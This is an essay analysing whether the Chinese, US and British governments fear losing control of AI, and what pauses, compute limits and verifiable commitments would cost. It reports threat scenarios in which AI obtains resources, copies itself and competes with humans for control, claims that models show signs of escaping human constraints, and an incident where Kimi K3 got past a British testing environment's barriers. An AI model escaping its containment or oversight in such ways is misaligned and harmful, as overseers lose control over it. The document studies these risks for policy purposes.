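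Trump's "joint guardrails" are weak evidence of anything. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that he gave no details, and leaders usually want to announce some agreement after a summit. China's phrase wasn't new, since Xi had told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

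Another explanation for Beijing's interest in guardrails is that it wants to slow American labs, which a limit on the most capable models would restrict before Chinese ones. But if this were its main aim, it should have welcomed the American lab leaders' call in September for a slowdown. Instead, its foreign ministry dismissed the debate as fear-mongering. Beijing may have been unwilling to accept a limit that American companies designed, whatever it thought of the danger.

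### Plans for losing control

China's government has described in unusual detail how humans could lose control of AI. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework, published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version, published a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival. China's general emergency plan, revised in 2025, also covers AI safety.

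Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register* listed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge, rather than as one of the 89 acute risks for which it described an emergency. Its examples of what might go wrong were an increase in disinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy. The second example is a concern about failing to benefit from AI's power.

Mentioning a danger in a plan is easy, and planners are supposed to list unlikely disasters, so it matters more whether a government then provides money or legal powers. In May 2026, China's regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. In November, China's economic planning agency promised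 faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

Those standards don't exist yet, but Beijing already has the power to keep a chatbot off the market. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public, though officials have mostly used it to control political content. It is less clear whether they would use it against a model that was hard to control. In August, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British testing environment. By early December, Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears in The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so any restrictions that resulted from the August incident didn't delay the company for long.

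In the United States, Trump's June order directs agencies to strengthen their computer defenses and find flaws in important software. These measures would help against a runaway AI agent as much as against a criminal, though the order's stated concern is hostile people and governments. The order provides little new money, and budget officials are to check whether existing grant programs have any to spare for tools that find such flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, has no power to restrict them. The Atlantic Council's article describes the center as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress is deadlocked.

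### What the *Qiushi* essay shows

In November 2026, *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

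*Qiushi* belongs to the Communist Party's Central Committee and regularly prints Xi's speeches, so its editors probably wouldn't publish a view that the leadership rejected. The essay is some evidence that some senior officials fear losing control of AI, or at least want party members to take the idea seriously. It doesn't show that Xi thinks extinction is likely, or that policy has changed.

The essay may also serve China's diplomacy. China wants a larger role in setting international rules for AI, and a danger that threatens everyone is a good argument for such rules. Chinese officials could make that argument without believing it. But the same fear had been appearing in technical documents since 2024, and those are less useful for influencing foreign audiences. It seems fairly likely that some people in Beijing really are worried, although the worry hasn't yet led China to give up much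 capability.

### Could governments be afraid but unable to act?

Governments that do little about loss of control might still fear it. They may not know how to limit AI safely, or may not trust their rivals to accept the same limits. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to solve this problem, so they evidently thought the existing ones weren't good enough.

The excuse is weaker for limits at home. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that the US government could slow American labs immediately, with almost no preparation. The simplest method would be a temporary pause, during which labs could use their chips only to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule might require labs to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else.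 Or the government could forbid labs from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended.

Their most ambitious option would have independent assessors estimate how dangerous each lab's work is and would set a limit, such as 1% existential risk per month. Such a limit is hard to choose, because a risk of 1% every month adds up to about 11% in a year. They also warn that a rule based on judgments of risk would be easier for a bad government to abuse.

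The order against Anthropic suggests that the government could enforce the simpler rules. The order reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply, and both models were offline that evening. It is doubtful that Congress ever gave the administration this authority, but the administration issued the order anyway when it feared hackers.

A president who fears AI might still decline to limit it because China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less capable American models to copy and fewer advanced methods to steal. China would therefore gain less ground during a pause, but it would still gain some because its labs also do their own research. Distrust of China is thus a reasonable excuse for refusing a long pause, but a poor one for refusing to require better monitoring inside American labs.

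### What a binding promise would cost

Distrust would also be a problem if Washington sincerely wanted to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest study a promise not to use AI to threaten rivals' survival. That is different from a promise to slow AI down, but both would be hard to make credible, for similar reasons.

Suppose a hostile American government could gain $10 trillion by forcing its rivals to submit, but would lose $1 trillion in trade and alliances by breaking its promise. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. The promise would be credible only if even the most aggressive plausible government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. Ordinary embarrassment wouldn't be enough, and American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to China and benefited from it.

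China would also have to consider the presidents who come after the one who signed. If each new president has a 20% chance of being willing to break the promise, it has only about a 51% chance of surviving three changes of president. Patell and Guest add that even the same leader may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

A stronger commitment would make it difficult or impossible to use the lead as a weapon, for example by designing hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain abilities. The United States would then lose part of what makes the lead valuable. A mutual slowdown would instead require each side to let the other inspect its data centers, and inspectors might learn secrets that helped their own country catch up.

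A government that limits its own AI, even to its own disadvantage, might only want to avoid a preventive attack. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep relations with Moscow stable rather than to win a war.

A government would give up much less by funding ways to verify an AI slowdown than by accepting one. Researchers could develop chips that report how people use them, or methods that let inspectors check a training run without seeing the model. A government that feared AI but distrusted its rivals would have a strong reason to fund this work, because it could not safely agree to a slowdown without verification. A government that feared only its rivals would have less use for the work, especially if it expected to stay ahead.
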